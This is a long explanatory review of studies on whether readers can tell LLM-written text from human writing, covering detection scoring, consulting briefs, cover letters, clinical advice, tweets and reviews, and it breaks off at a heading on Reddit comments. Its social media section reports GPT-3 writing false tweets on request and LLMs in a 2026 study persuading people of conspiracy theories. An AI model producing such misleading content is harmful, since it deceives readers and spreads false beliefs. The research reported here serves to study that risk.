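# Can people tell text written by a language model from text written by a person? Studies in consulting, social media, peer review and teaching

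## What do these studies ask readers to do, and how are the answers scored?

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that writes text in answer to an instruction. It writes by repeatedly computing which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next and adding one. According to *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), the model first learns the regularities of language from a huge collection of text. Its developer then turns it into an assistant by training it to imitate example dialogues and to favour the kind of answer that human or AI judges prefer. Its prose is usually grammatical, fluent and orderly, and readers have long taken those qualities as signs of a careful human author.

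People draw conclusions about a writer from the writing. A manager judges an analyst by a memo, voters may take a post for the opinion of a fellow citizen, an editor relies on a review as the judgement of an expert who has read the manuscript, and a teacher grades an essay as evidence of what the student has learned. These inferences go wrong if an LLM supplied the wording and the reader doesn't notice. Researchers have been testing whether readers notice since about 2020, and in most of the studies readers did little better than guessing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 experiments from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices, and 17 of them found no good evidence that people could do better than guessing. Average accuracy was 58% for the kinds of text that evaluators use to judge competence, such as application statements, manuscripts and essays. How good that is depends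 on what the readers had to do and how the researchers scored their answers.

### The basic experiment

Researchers collect texts written by people and have an LLM write others on the same task or topic. A few studies add texts that a person and an LLM both contributed to. Readers see the texts without labels and judge whether a person or an LLM wrote each one. Many studies also ask readers how confident they are and how good, clear or trustworthy the text seems.

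A reader judging a finished essay has a harder task than the interrogator in Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, who questions an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that the interrogator can follow up a suspicious answer with another question, whereas the reader has only the text.

Warning people beforehand also makes a difference. In a small chat experiment with 21 women, which Ramos includes, Kober and colleagues told some participants that their partner might be a chatbot. Those participants were right 85% of the time, and the others were right 52% of the time. Nearly all experiments in this field warn readers simply by asking the question, so they measure how well people can spot machine-written text when they are looking for it, which a manager skimming a memo probably isn't doing.

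Two formats are common. In the one-text format, the reader labels a single text "human" or "AI". In the pair format, the reader sees two texts, knows that an LLM wrote exactly one of them, and has to pick it out. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) used pairs in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*. They took passages from a large collection of Czech writing, had OpenAI's GPT-4o continue each passage in the same style, and placed about 100 words of GPT-4o's continuation beside about 100 words of the real one. Each of the 254 participants judged 17 pairs. For each pair, they said which text read more easily and which one a human wrote, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

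### Counting right and wrong answers

The obvious score is the percentage of correct answers, which has to be compared with chance, the accuracy expected from guessing. Chance is 50% when half the texts are AI-written and there are two possible answers, but it changes with the number of answers. *LLM or Human?*, a 2026 experiment on research summaries, let readers choose among "LLM-generated", "human-written" and "human-written with LLM edits". Guessers would be right one time in three, and the experiment found that readers did no better.

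Two rates show which kinds of mistakes readers made, which the percentage of correct answers does not. The hit rate is the share of AI-written texts that readers correctly call AI-written, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human-written texts that they wrongly call AI-written. Together they also show response bias, a tendency to give one answer whatever the text. In *LLM or Human?* readers chose "LLM-generated" only about 10% of the time. A reader who rarely chooses that answer will get most human texts right and most AI-written ones wrong, even if they can't tell the two apart.

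Suppose four readers each judge the same 100 texts, of which an LLM wrote 50.

| Reader | AI-written texts called "AI" (of 50) | Human texts called "AI" (of 50) | Correct answers (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "human" | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Has some ability, no leaning | 30 | 20 | 60 | 0.51 |
| Has some ability, rarely answers "AI" | 15 | 5 | 60 | 0.76 |

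The first two readers both score 50%, and neither can tell AI-written text from human writing. If these were student essays, the reader who always says "human" would miss all 50 AI-written essays and accuse nobody, while the coin-flipper would catch 25 and falsely accuse 25 students. The last two readers both score 60%, but the cautious one is the better judge, as the final column shows.

### What d′ measures

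The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") comes from signal detection theory, which grew in the 1950s out of the engineering of noisy communication channels. The theory assumes that every text gives the reader an impression of how AI-like it is, and that these impressions vary even among texts from the same source. If the reader has any ability to tell the two sources apart, AI-written texts will seem more AI-like on average than human ones, though the two ranges overlap. The reader answers "AI" whenever the impression exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms. d′ measures ability as the distance between the two averages, while response bias depends on where the reader sets the threshold.

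The formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a share into the point on the bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. The z of the hit rate is how far the threshold lies below the average AI-written text, and the z of the false-alarm rate is how far it lies below the average human-written text. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the threshold and leaves the distance between the two averages.

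For the third reader in the table, the hit rate is 30/50 = 0.6 and the false-alarm rate is 20/50 = 0.4. Since z(0.6) = 0.253 and z(0.4) = −0.253, d′ is about 0.51. This means that the average AI-written text seems about half a standard deviation more AI-like to this reader than the average human-written text. The cautious reader has rates of 0.3 and 0.1, so d′ is −0.524 − (−1.282), or about 0.76. Georgeson's *Sensitivity and Bias* also shows that d′ can differ when accuracy is the same, using imaginary doctors and an imaginary machine that look for tumours in X-rays. Both are right 80% of the time, but the doctors have a d′ of 1.68 and the machine, which answers "tumour" too readily, has a d′ of 2.36.

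d′ can't be calculated directly for a reader who always answers "human", because both rates are zero and z(0) is minus infinity. According to Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, most researchers set d′ to zero in this case. Another method adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the number of texts of each kind, before computing the rates. This also gives the reader a d′ of zero. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this second method. Its participants could also answer "not sure", but the analysis excludes those answers from the hit and false-alarm rates, so its d′ describes participants only when they committed to a judgment.

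d′ is free of response bias only if the judge's impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of text, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that plain yes-or-no answers cannot show whether they do. d′ can also fall below zero. Chance can cause this in a small sample, but a tendency to answer "human" cannot, because, as Laubrock explains, that tendency shifts the threshold for all texts alike. A d′ reliably below zero means that the judge notices a real difference between the texts but takes it as a sign of the wrong source.

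*Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (Chein, Martinez and Barone, 2024) reports both accuracy and d′. Participants judged single texts, which were either human-written texts from social media and blogs or AI-written counterparts. They correctly identified 61% of the human texts and 53% of the AI-written ones, which gives a hit rate of 53% and a false-alarm rate of 39%. They leaned slightly towards answering "human". Overall accuracy was 57%, and d′, averaged over participants, was 0.40.

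### Why pairs give higher scores

A score of 64% on pairs and a score of 60% on single texts can reflect the same ability. With single texts and no response bias, the best threshold lies midway between the two averages, d′/2 from each. The share of correct answers is therefore Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. With a pair, the reader needs no threshold and picks the text that seems more AI-like. The difference between the reader's impressions of the two texts is d′ on average. Because both impressions vary, the standard deviation of that difference is √2 (about 1.41), so accuracy is Φ(d′/√2).

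So our third reader, with a d′ of 0.51, would get 60% of single texts right and 64% of pairs. With a d′ of 1 the figures are 69% and 76%, and with a d′ of 2 they are 84% and 92%. The second text helps, and so does knowing that exactly one of the two is AI-written, but a teacher judging a single essay has neither kind of evidence.

Chein and colleagues had the same people do both tasks, and they scored 57% on single texts and 78% on pairs. The change of format explains only a small part of that difference under the formula, because a d′ of 0.40 predicts about 61% on pairs and a score of 78% needs a d′ of about 1.1. The pairs were social media comments and the single texts were other material, so most of the difference probably comes from comments being easier to tell apart, or from something about direct comparison that the simple theory leaves out. Participants in the Czech experiment who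 got no feedback were right about 55.4% of the pairs, which would correspond to about 54% on single texts by the same formula.

Judgements of pairs can still be biased. Some people favour the first or the second item, and the wording of the question can also matter. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed more than 3,800 people pairs of short answers about the characters in a story. With answers from OpenAI's GPT-5, d′ was 0.77 when people were asked to find the AI's answer and 0.27 when they were asked to find the human's, although the two tasks are logically the same.

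### Base rates and confidence

In most experiments, half of the texts are AI-written. Outside the laboratory this share, called the base rate, may be anything, and it largely determines how far an accusation can be trusted. Schnell gives the example of an imaginary detector (software that estimates whether a text was AI-written) that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones. If half of all essays are AI-written, 95% of the essays it flags are AI-written. If only 1% are, then among 10,000 essays it flags 95 correctly and 495 wrongly, so only 16% of its flags are right.

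Human readers do much worse. Suppose our third reader, with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, judges 100 essays, 10 of them AI-written. The reader flags 6 of those 10 and 36 of the 90 written by people, so six out of every seven flags are wrong. A sensible judge who knows that AI-written texts are rare will require stronger evidence before answering "AI". Landy reports in *Signal Detection Theory* that people typically move their threshold in the right direction, but not as far as they should.

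Confidence ratings let researchers check calibration, the match between how sure readers say they are and how often they are right. When well-calibrated readers say they are 80% sure, they are right 80% of the time, and overconfident readers are right less often. Ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 cannot be compared directly with the percentage of correct answers, but accuracy should at least rise with confidence. In the study by Milička and colleagues, accuracy fell as confidence rose among participants who got no feedback, and the answers they gave with the highest confidence were right less than half the time.

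### What "no better than chance" means

Many papers conclude that readers cannot detect AI-written text because the readers' accuracy was "not significantly different from chance". The phrase means that guessing alone would produce a result at least as far from 50% more than one time in twenty, the conventional cutoff. It doesn't show that the readers were guessing. We invented the third reader in the table to have real ability, but this reader narrowly fails the usual test, because someone who flips a coin for 100 texts will get at most 40 or at least 60 right about 5.7% of the time. With only 20 texts, a reader whose true accuracy is 60% would fail the test about seven times in eight.

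The range of values that fit the data is more informative. For 60 correct answers out of 100 it runs from roughly 50% to 70%, which leaves room for no ability and for a fair amount. The Czech participants without feedback averaged 55.4%, with a range of 52.0% to 58.7%, so they had some ability and it was small. *Can Humans Tell?*, an experiment on news texts, announces that AI-written text "is not detectable by participants" on the strength of a non-significant test (p = .38). The better argument in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) is the size of the difference. Participants' ratings of the two kinds of text differed by only 0.04 standard deviations over 2,318 judgements, and with that many judgements a large average ability would have shown up. (The paper counts 1,054 participants and a minimum of five texts each, which would come to more than 5,000 judgements, so some caution is in order.)

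Small studies have the reverse problem. Ramos computed the range for every experiment from the number of readers, ignoring how many texts each reader had judged. Ramos therefore does not count two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme as clearly better than chance, although they spotted the AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

A few people may also do well even when the average is near 50%. In Chein and colleagues' study, the best tenth of readers were right more than 70% of the time on single texts. Some of that will be luck, as with the top scores in any ranking, but luck would not explain why scores also rose with performance on a test of abstract reasoning.

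Zhao and colleagues consider two explanations for why readers do poorly. The text may hold no trace of its source that any judge could use, or readers may miss a trace that is there. To test this, they trained a simple statistical model on countable features such as length, typing errors and punctuation. It told GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, which rules out the first explanation for those texts. The model's accuracy can't be fairly compared with that of the human readers, because the model had labelled examples to learn from.

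## Can managers in a consulting firm tell when their analysts used ChatGPT?

Managers in consulting firms build their client pitches partly from junior analysts' drafts. They know these documents well and are responsible for their contents. In *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025) tested whether 130 mid-level managers in legal, audit and advisory roles at one major consulting firm could tell when an analyst had used ChatGPT. Managers who did not know how the drafts were produced suspected ChatGPT in about three quarters of those written with it, and almost as often in those written without it.

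### The briefs and the managers

When a potential client invites proposals, a manager typically asks junior analysts for a research brief and takes material from it for the pitch. The researchers wrote four invitations from fictitious clients, which kept real clients' data out of the experiment. They hired two master's students with consulting experience to act as the analysts and paid them €17 an hour.

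The students first wrote four briefs together without an LLM. Each brief covered the client's problem, the proposed solution, how to carry it out, the expected outcomes, the team and the timeline. The students then revised all four with ChatGPT 3.5, prompting it however they liked, and used 138 prompts, or about 34 per brief. *GPT in the Loop*, an earlier conference paper by Yang, Allen and colleagues on the first managers to take part, sorts the prompts by purpose. For example, the students asked ChatGPT 22 times to infer what outcomes a client could expect and 16 times to rework the problem statement.

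The revised briefs are therefore mixed text. People wrote the first draft, ChatGPT changed or added wording, and people chose what to keep. A hit here means suspecting ChatGPT in a revised brief, and a false alarm means suspecting it in an original.

The managers took part during a training course on generative AI. Before reading anything, they estimated how likely it was that the two analysts had used ChatGPT. They then read both versions of a brief, rated each one, guessed how many hours it had taken, and said whether they thought the analysts had used ChatGPT for it. Of the 130 managers, 92 completed the survey. The researchers told 43 of these 92 which version was which and didn't tell the other 49.

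This task falls between the one-text format and the pair format. The 49 uninformed managers could compare two versions of the same brief, but they didn't know that analysts had used ChatGPT for exactly one of them, so they could suspect both or neither.

### What the managers believed

| Managers | Believed ChatGPT was used for the revised brief | Believed ChatGPT was used for the original brief |
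|---|---|---|
| Uninformed (49) | 77.55% | 73.47% |
| Informed (43) | 83.72% | 44.19% |

The percentages for the uninformed managers correspond to 38 and 36 out of 49, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate differ by two managers. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.68, which is far from statistically significant. The managers' answers were right 52% of the time, and d′ comes to about 0.13.

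At least 25 of the 49 managers must have suspected both versions, because otherwise the two counts could not be so high. A manager this suspicious will catch most analysts who use ChatGPT but will also wrongly suspect most who don't.

The average estimate before reading was 44.9%, so the managers were much more suspicious afterwards. The briefs themselves may have caused this, if smooth business prose now strikes people as artificial. The setting probably contributed too, because handing out two versions of the same brief on a course about generative AI strongly suggests that somebody used ChatGPT.

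The researchers told the informed managers that the analysts had written the original brief without ChatGPT, but 44% of these managers (19 of 43) still thought the analysts had used it. HEC Paris (2025), the business school where the researchers work, calls this a "trust gap" in its press release. Inattention may explain some of these answers, because 7 of the 43 made the opposite mistake and said that the analysts had not used ChatGPT for the brief labelled as ChatGPT-assisted. If about 7 also misread or overlooked the label on the original, that would leave 12 who really doubted it. They had some reason for doubt, as the same two analysts had openly used ChatGPT for the other version.

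### Why it may pay to say nothing

Managers rated the revised briefs 0.389 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale, which is a modest gain. In the first session, ratings of how engaging a brief was, also on a seven-point scale, had a standard deviation of 1.37. By that measure, the gain would be a little over a quarter of a standard deviation.

Disclosure lowered the managers' estimates of how many hours the analysts had worked by about a third (0.387 in the logarithm of hours). But the revised briefs had taken longer than the originals, because the students had to write the original before revising it. The managers' guesses were poor in any case. Those in the first session guessed 14.6 hours on average, with answers ranging from 1 to 100, while the students spent about five hours on each document (38.5 hours on all eight).

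Yang and colleagues interpret these results with agency theory, the economics of delegated work. A principal (here the firm, represented by the manager) relies on an agent (the analyst) whose actions it can't fully observe. The agent knows more about the work than the principal and may want different things. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs.

In this case, ChatGPT improves the rating of a brief and the manager can't tell that the analyst used it. An analyst who keeps quiet gets the better rating and full credit for the hours, while one who discloses loses some of that credit. The firm carries much of the risk, because the client will hold it responsible if the analyst pasted the client's confidential information into a prompt or if ChatGPT invented a fact that ended up in the pitch. The researchers call undisclosed use "shadow adoption".

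The argument is plausible, but the experiment shows only how managers respond to disclosure. The claim that analysts will therefore conceal their use of ChatGPT is a prediction. Nobody in the experiment hid anything, since the researchers decided which managers to inform, and the two students earned an hourly wage and had no promotion at stake. Disclosure also didn't clearly lower the managers' opinion of the text. In the first session, informed managers wanted to put about 13 percentage points more of both versions into the pitch than uninformed managers did, but this result is uncertain because the analysis included only 27 managers.

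According to HEC Paris, the researchers propose mandatory disclosure, an agreement on who bears which risks, monitoring of AI use, and incentives that recognise the work analysts do with AI. If there were only a disclosure rule, analysts who followed it would give up credit, and managers would have trouble catching anyone who broke it. In the first session, managers' support for analysts disclosing ChatGPT use averaged 4.3 out of 5, but their willingness to disclose their own use to a supervisor was about 0.7 points lower. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), an analysis of 1,250 interviews with professionals about AI at work, likewise argues that disclosure policies can produce compliant statements while people go on concealing the use that matters, and that the policies fail when they ignore who is in a position to inspect the work.

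### How firm is the result?

The quality result is the weakest part of the study. The students wrote each revised brief after they had worked through the problem once, and a second pass often improves a document whatever tools the writer uses. *GPT in the Loop* says that the design guarantees that the differences come from ChatGPT, but also concedes that the students could have made changes unrelated to ChatGPT's answers. A third version, revised without an LLM, would have separated the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of revising.

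The authorship result doesn't have this problem, but it is narrow. Both versions started from the same human draft, so the managers had to notice what ChatGPT had added. That is a realistic task, since many analysts presumably use ChatGPT this way, but we can infer little from it about whether managers would recognise a memo that ChatGPT had written from scratch.

The sample is also small. If we treat the 98 answers as independent, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points below the false-alarm rate to 21 points above it. That range includes a d′ of 0.5, which corresponds to about 60% accuracy on single texts for a judge with no response bias. So the managers had no large ability to detect ChatGPT's contribution, but they may have had a small one.

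However, each manager judged both versions, so the answers are not independent, and the researchers tested them as if different people had judged each version. The proper test counts only the managers who suspected just one of the two versions. The percentages don't show how many there were, but every number compatible with them gives a p-value between 0.5 and 0.84, so the conclusion doesn't change. A paired analysis could still narrow the range of plausible differences if managers who suspected one version usually suspected the other.

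The experiment is also old for this field. The first session took place in June 2023, and only 4 of its 27 managers had used ChatGPT or a similar model for work. Managers have since seen far more AI-written text, and the models have changed a lot. It isn't obvious which of these changes has had the larger effect on managers' ability to tell.

### Recruiters reading cover letters

A larger experiment with recruiters had much the same result. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026), in *Labor market signals*, had 137 students in the Netherlands write cover letters for entry-level jobs at four large companies, including Philips and PwC. Only some of the students could use ChatGPT 3.5, and the company recruiters who graded the letters did not know this. The researchers chose six letters from each group, with nearly equal average grades, and showed five of the twelve to each of 401 human resources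 professionals found through the online research panel Prolific.

One group of these recruiters was told only that some applicants had used ChatGPT, and had to identify those applicants' letters. They were right 49% of the time (p = 0.51), and the more confident recruiters were no more accurate. Like the managers, recruiters in the experiment expected AI use to be common, believing on average that 61% of applicants use LLMs.

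This is firmer evidence than the consulting experiment. If a third of the recruiters did this task, they made about 670 judgements, and their accuracy was plausibly between about 45% and 53%. They had also had more time to get used to ChatGPT, since the trial's registration, *Cover Letter Evaluations and LLMs*, scheduled the experiment for November 2024. But twelve letters is a small selection, and choosing letters of equal quality removed a clue that recruiters might have used. Many of these letters were also mixed text.

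Another group of recruiters learned which letters were written with help from ChatGPT. They did not mark those letters down, but they rated the unassisted letters higher than recruiters who had to guess did, and they were more likely to invite the writers to an interview. Abbas Nejad and colleagues found this advantage mainly among the best letters. Using ChatGPT therefore puts an applicant at a disadvantage only when recruiters know that other applicants did not use it.

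Employers can respond to AI-written letters without identifying any of them. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed 5 million cover letters on Freelancer, an online freelance marketplace that introduced an AI letter-writing tool in April 2023. Workers used the tool for 16.8% of all letters. After it was introduced, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job post and whether the employer replied fell by 51%, and employers gave more weight to work histories. It is sensible for employers to rely less on tailoring when it takes almost no effort, but applicants who tailor their letters by hand then benefit less from doing so.

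### Clinicians reading psychological advice

Mixed text can't explain every failure, because clinicians also did poorly with advice that an LLM had written almost entirely. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, took readers' questions and experts' answers from the mental health column of the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. They built a chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4, gave it 20 earlier columns to draw on, and told it to write like a psychologist answering readers. The clinicians, 40 psychologists and three psychotherapists, then read the chatbot's answers to six other questions alongside the experts' answers. Each clinician judged one to six pairs, 2.4 on average.

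The clinicians identified the source correctly 45% of the time (p = .27). They had plenty of text to judge, since the experts' answers in the collection had a median length of 834 words. Even if each of the 104 pairs counts as only one judgement, the plausible range for accuracy is about 35% to 55%, so it is unlikely that the clinicians could tell the sources apart well enough to be useful.

They also rated the chatbot's answers higher for emotional empathy, with an average of 3.45 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.05 for the experts' answers. The difference in scientific quality was not significant.

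The clinicians' ratings followed who they thought had written an answer much more closely than who had actually written it. Emotional empathy averaged 4.12 for answers they attributed to an expert and 2.42 for those they attributed to AI. In about 94% of cases they preferred the answer they believed came from an expert. Franke Föyen and colleagues see this as a bias in favour of human experts, but clinicians may also have decided that a machine wrote an answer because they found it cold. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the clinicians guessed the source themselves and the researchers did not assign labels at random.

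The study has other limits. The researchers stopped recruiting before they reached their planned sample of at least 64 clinicians. One expert had written two thirds of the human answers, so the clinicians were largely comparing GPT-4 with one person. The researchers had also lightly edited the chatbot's answers to remove signs of AI writing such as bullet points. This made the test of the prose stricter, but people who paste in a chatbot's answer unedited may leave those signs in place.

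### Teachers of business writing reading refusal emails

Some professional readers do much better. *A Genre, Scoring, and Authorship Analysis of AI-Generated and Human-Written Refusal Emails* (Wilson and Rose, 2025) examines emails that refuse either a colleague's request that someone run a workshop or a client's request for extra places on one. Such emails are hard to write well because the writer has to say no without damaging the relationship. ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Gemini each wrote 18 emails, and six experienced trainers in professional skills together wrote another 18 from the same prompts.

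The 36 readers, who had taught business English or professional skills, each judged one email from each source. They correctly identified 68.1% of the AI-written emails (49 of 72) and 86.1% of the human ones (31 of 36), for an overall accuracy of 74%.

That overall figure should be compared with 67%, the score of a reader who always answered "AI", because two thirds of the emails were AI-written. These readers answered "AI" exactly half the time. They gave that answer for 68% of the AI-written emails and 14% of the human-written ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.6. The consulting managers' d′ was close to zero.

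The readers explained their answers by pointing to tone, wording and structure. They described AI-written emails as cold, long-winded and full of stock phrases such as "apologize for any inconvenience caused". They took small mistakes and shortened words such as "Thurs" as signs that a person had written the email. The emails did differ in how they worded a refusal, which a reader could use to tell them apart. In 34 of the 36 AI-written emails, the refusal came before the explanation. The trainers left the refusal implicit in two thirds of their emails to clients, and when they refused explicitly, they always explained first.

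These readers may have succeeded where the managers failed because an LLM had written each AI email from a single prompt, with no human draft or editing. The emails were also refusals, which call for tact towards a particular person, and the models of early 2024 tended to use a formula instead. Wilson and Rose found both the writers and the readers through one researcher's network, and both groups taught professional communication. The readers may therefore have recognised habits they teach, and ordinary employees' emails could have been harder to tell from ChatGPT's.

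The human emails also scored highest for quality, averaging 11.2 out of 15 against 10.3 for Gemini's and 8.9 for ChatGPT's, but their lead over Gemini's was not significant. A third of these scores came from one of the two researchers, who may have known the source of each email. The authorship figures exclude that researcher's answers but rest on few judgements. With 36 human emails, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 29%.

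More recent evidence also suggests that professional readers have some ability to recognize AI-written text. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), most admissions officers at one university could tell AI-written essays from human ones, though imperfectly.

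## Can social media users tell AI-written posts and disinformation from real ones?

Social media users read short posts by strangers and have to judge whether a post is true and whether a person wrote it. These are separate questions, because people also post falsehoods and an LLM can write accurate posts. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) asked 697 people both questions. The participants could not tell whether a person or GPT-3 had written a tweet, but they were good at telling whether it was true.

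### The GPT-3 tweets

The researchers registered their plan before collecting data. They chose 11 topics that attract false claims, such as climate change, vaccines and autism, and the flat Earth. For each topic they asked GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, for ten accurate tweets and ten false ones. One prompt was "Write a tweet to explain why climate change is real." GPT-3 produced accurate tweets for 99 of 101 requests, but false tweets for only 80 of 102. Spitale and colleagues suspect that the training data explains the difference, since it probably contained many texts debunking the best-known myths.

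For comparison, the researchers searched Twitter for recent tweets on the same topics. Two of them independently checked every tweet, counted it as false if any part was false, and kept only tweets they agreed on. For each topic, they selected five true and five false tweets by Twitter users, and five true and five false ones by GPT-3, for a total of 220.

The participants joined the study through Facebook advertisements in October and November 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Each saw one tweet per topic, shown as an image with an invented name and username. They said whether the tweet was accurate or contained disinformation, and whether a real person or an AI had written it.

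| Tweet | Called accurate | Called AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| True, by a Twitter user | 72% | 33% |
| True, by GPT-3 | 84% | 34% |
| False, by a Twitter user | 8% | 40% |
| False, by GPT-3 | 11% | 40% |

### Could participants tell who wrote a tweet?

Participants called 37% of GPT-3's tweets and 37% of the Twitter users' tweets AI-written. Because the two rates are equal, d′, a measure of how well participants could tell the two kinds of tweets apart, is zero.

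Participants in the study by Spitale and colleagues answered "real person" 63% of the time, whoever had written the tweet. This response bias alone explains the paper's finding that they recognised the source better when a person had written the tweet (63%, against 37% for GPT-3's tweets).

The result is much firmer than the one from the consulting firm. The participants judged 11 tweets each, which gave about 7,700 judgements. If we treat these as independent, the true hit rate is unlikely to differ from the false-alarm rate by more than two or three percentage points. Participants were a little more likely to suspect AI when a tweet was false, but this didn't help them because half of the false tweets came from people.

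Participants also became less confident that they could recognise AI-written text. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy), their average rating of how easy this would be fell from about 2.7 before the test to 1.7 afterwards, before they saw their scores. Spitale and colleagues propose a "resignation theory", in which people faced with a lot of hard-to-judge information give up evaluating it. A simpler explanation is that participants tried the task and correctly judged it to be difficult. Their average rating for recognising disinformation rose from 3.05 to 3.49, and they had done well at that task.

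### Did GPT-3's tweets mislead people more?

Participants mistakenly judged 11% of GPT-3's false tweets accurate, compared with 8% of the false tweets by Twitter users (p = 0.0032). The difference was four times as large for true tweets, with participants accepting 84% of GPT-3's and 72% of the users'. Across all tweets, they judged accuracy correctly for 87% of GPT-3's and 82% of the users'.

Participants were more likely to believe a tweet if GPT-3 had written it, whether or not it was true. This may be because GPT-3 wrote more clearly. They spent an average of 21 seconds on a true tweet by GPT-3 and 29 seconds on one by a user, although the tweets were about the same length. But the comparison favours GPT-3, which was instructed to explain a point, while people on Twitter often joke or assume readers know the context. Spitale and colleagues acknowledge that tweets by public health institutions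 might have done better than those by random users.

They argue that even small differences matter when there are a great many posts. That may be right for the true tweets, where a 12-point gain would be useful in a health campaign. The three-point difference for false tweets is less convincing. It rests on 55 tweets from each source, and the significance test allows for chance in the choice of participants but not in the choice of tweets, so a few unusually plausible tweets could have produced it. Participants who called a tweet accurate were also not necessarily persuaded by it, since some will have believed the claim already. The number of false posts people see probably matters more than a difference this small in how believable each one is.

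Newer models can mislead people far more in conversation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM that argued for or against it. The LLMs substantially raised belief when they argued for the conspiracy and lowered it when they argued against it, and arguing against it was not consistently more effective. Participants rated the LLM as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy.

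Some other results were more encouraging. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs, and telling the LLMs to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracies, whereas GPT-3 had produced about four fifths of the false tweets that Spitale and colleagues asked for.

### Newer posts, whole accounts and health advice

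GPT-3 is now an old model, and a single tweet leaves out much of what people see on social media, such as a profile and earlier posts. More recent experiments give readers some of this context, but it doesn't seem to help much. Ramos's review includes a 2026 experiment by Saucier and colleagues in which 565 American students and other adults judged whether social media accounts belonged to people or to bots (accounts run by software), and performed essentially at chance. One of the experiment's two accuracy figures was the only one of the 34 in the review to fall clearly below 50%. A tendency to answer "human" could produce such a score if most of the accounts were bots, so the bots didn't necessarily seem more human than the people did.

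University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us* describes an earlier experiment in which the researchers modelled the profiles and political views of ten invented personas on accounts that had successfully spread misinformation. Users struggled to identify the bots in political discussions, and the choice of LLM made little difference. The researchers had expected Llama 2, a smaller model, to be easier to spot, but short comments are apparently too simple a task to expose a model's weaknesses.

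In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) showed each of 99 Polish students one of three dialogues about exercise and mental health, all written by GPT-4. One was accurate, another contained unsupported claims such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and the third contained the fabricated claim that electromagnetic fields from muscles realign neural pathways. When asked who had created the dialogue, 61.6% of the students said AI was involved, 28.3% thought it was a conversation between two people, and the rest were unsure.

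None of the dialogues came from people, so the 61.6% is a hit rate without a false-alarm rate and can't show that the students could recognise AI. The dialogues also depicted a user asking an AI assistant for advice, which may have revealed the answer.

The students did notice the difference in content, rating the credibility of the accurate dialogue at 5.3 out of 7 on average and the other two at 3.7 and 3.4. Those who scored higher on intellectual humility, or acknowledging the limits of their own knowledge about health, found the false dialogues less credible but were no better at identifying AI. Rządeczka and colleagues conclude that teaching people to evaluate content may protect them better than teaching them to detect AI. With only 33 students per dialogue, the study could easily have missed a modest link between judging credibility and detecting AI. But the study of GPT-3 tweets had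 a similar result, in that people who could not tell whether a person or GPT-3 had written a tweet could usually recognize false information.

### Product reviews

Reviews are harder to check because the reader hasn't visited the restaurant or used the product. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) found that people distinguished real product reviews from LLM-written ones with 50.8% accuracy. LLMs given the same task did no better. The LLMs tended to accept reviews as real, while people were suspicious of positive reviews and especially likely to mistake fake negative ones for real.

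That suspicion has some basis. A UK government study that Meng and colleagues cite found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was probably fake, and that most of the fakes were positive. But the suspicion doesn't help much when an LLM can write negative reviews as easily as positive ones.

A study of restaurant reviews found similar results. Balázs Kovács of Yale took real Yelp reviews from 2019, too early for an LLM to have plausibly written them, and asked GPT-4 to write others about the same restaurants in a similar length and style, including typos and words in capitals. AAU's *AI Can Write a More Believable Restaurant Review Than a Human Can*, a 2024 account of the study that first appeared at Yale, describes two experiments.

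In one study, 151 people each classified 20 reviews as written by a person or by AI, and Kovács promised a bonus to anyone who got at least 16 right. Six people earned it. Someone who was guessing would score that high only about once in 170 attempts, so we would expect roughly one winner by chance. A few of the participants probably had some real ability.

In the other experiment, people rated each review on a five-point scale from "most likely human" to "most likely AI". They identified about half of the human reviews but only about a third of GPT-4's. They were more confident when they mistook a GPT-4 review for a person's. The errors and capitals that Kovács requested may have contributed, since readers tend to take these as signs of a human author.

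Ramos's review includes two further studies of restaurant reviews. One found accuracy of 53.2% among 151 consumers, and the other found about 50% over 800 judgements by 80 people. Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites should verify that reviewers bought the product, which would not require anyone to judge the prose.

### The covert comments on Reddit

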